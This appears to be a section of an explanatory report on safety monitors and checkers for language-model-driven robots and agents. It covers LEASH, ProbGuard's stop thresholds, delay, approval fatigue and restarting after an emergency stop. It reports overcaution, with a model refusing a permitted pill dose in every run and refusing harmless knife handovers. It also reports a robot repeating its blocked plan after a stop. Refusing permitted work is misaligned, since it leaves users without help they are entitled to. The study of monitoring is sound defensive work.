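These are large improvements, but the three checks account for only part of them. LEASH also gives the planner 13 safety rules that it otherwise lacks. One forbids carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry, which is the danger in some of the test tasks. The check on the task caught only about half of the unsafe requests, and Astra and Sol refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules and the checks separately because of the cost.

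Results for sudden events were mixed. Luna's harmful runs fell from 35 of 45 to 8, but Gemini's rose from 8 to 9. Across all runs, Luna still caused harm in about one in eight, partly because it moved the arm erratically, which a check on the intended action can't correct. Astra caused no harm in 276 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

### What intervention costs

A system that stops nearly everything can avoid nearly all harm, but it will also finish few tasks. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be. Its monitor learns from 30 recorded runs of each task how likely one situation is to lead to another, then estimates the chance that the current run will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or warns it and asks it to reconsider. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini,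 an old model, on simulated household tasks.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop if it is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if it is below 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Ask the agent to reconsider if it is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

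Asking the agent to reconsider preserved most of the completed tasks and removed about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. Stopping the agent at the same threshold scored as safer, but the run ends when the monitor stops the agent. The score therefore leaves out anything that happens afterward, such as the danger from a stove left on while the agent is stopped in the garden.

False alarms also rise with the threshold. In simulated driving, the monitor gave no false alarms on safe runs at a threshold of 30%, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 50% and 100% at 70%. A low threshold can leave very little time to react, however. In one red-light scenario, the monitor warned 0.01 seconds before the violation at the 30% setting and 15 seconds before it at the 70% setting. The 70% setting is still useless in practice because it gave false alarms on every safe run.

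**Delay** depends on the checker and the task. LEASH added less than 2% to the duration of runs that took about four minutes. Each check took 1.5 to 2 seconds. That is fine for a slow robot arm, but a car at 30 m/s would travel 45 to 60 metres in that time. Using GPT-6 Luna as the checker raised Astra's safe successes to 88.41%, but each check took about 12 seconds.

It can be hard to tell which part of a system blocked a task. In one group of LEASH tasks, the robot had to put a single permitted pill into a drink and later refuse to add another. Astra refused even the first pill in all 15 runs, with or without LEASH. In the other 30 runs that tested its memory of earlier instructions, it succeeded every time without LEASH and 22 times with it. On a physical robot, Astra and three other leading models never managed to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or pass it a knife, with or without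 LEASH. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with an object such as a phone, the same models started the task immediately.

### Asking a person

Asking a person to decide works only if that person has time to think and a reason to take the request seriously. Suppose one command in 1,000 is unsafe, and a checker flags 95% of unsafe commands and 5% of safe ones. For every 1,000 commands, it will send about 51 requests for approval, about 50 of them for safe commands. Someone who has approved 50 safe commands may well approve the unsafe one too.

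There is little direct evidence on how well people review language-model planners' requests for approval. The LEASH experiments don't test this, because the researchers granted every request with the same reply. The trapped-ion system limits the number of requests by asking people only about sensitive actions and cases its filter can't decide. Its multi-use tokens reduce interruptions further, but they require the person to approve later uses in advance, without seeing the conditions at the time of each use.

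A useful request to Dana would give the exact dose, the reason for the warning and the deadline for her answer. If she doesn't answer in time, perhaps because she is at the dentist and doesn't see the request, the system should default to the fail-safe and never give the dose.

### Restarting after a stop

Recovery can fail even when the stop works. In one trial by Lima and colleagues, a user pressed the emergency stop to keep a robot arm from hitting a table, and the robot correctly waited. But when the user released the stop, the robot tried to pick up the same screwdriver. The model had information that someone had stopped the arm, but it did not use this as a reason to change the plan. The user had to intervene a second time and ask for the power drill instead.

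Other recoveries went better. When a taut cable triggered the emergency stop as the robot grasped a bleach bottle, the robot paused for help and then finished the task. In repeated simulations, the farm robot interrupted its route when its battery ran low, recharged, and continued where it had left off. In those cases, a person or the robot had dealt with the cause before work resumed, whereas releasing the emergency stop did not make the screwdriver safer to reach.

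The harness should therefore treat a restart as a new plan, reading the state and checking the plan again. It should also reject the command that led to the stop unless something relevant has changed. If Dana's assistant stops at 11:55, it should check how much insulin the pump has already delivered before proposing more.
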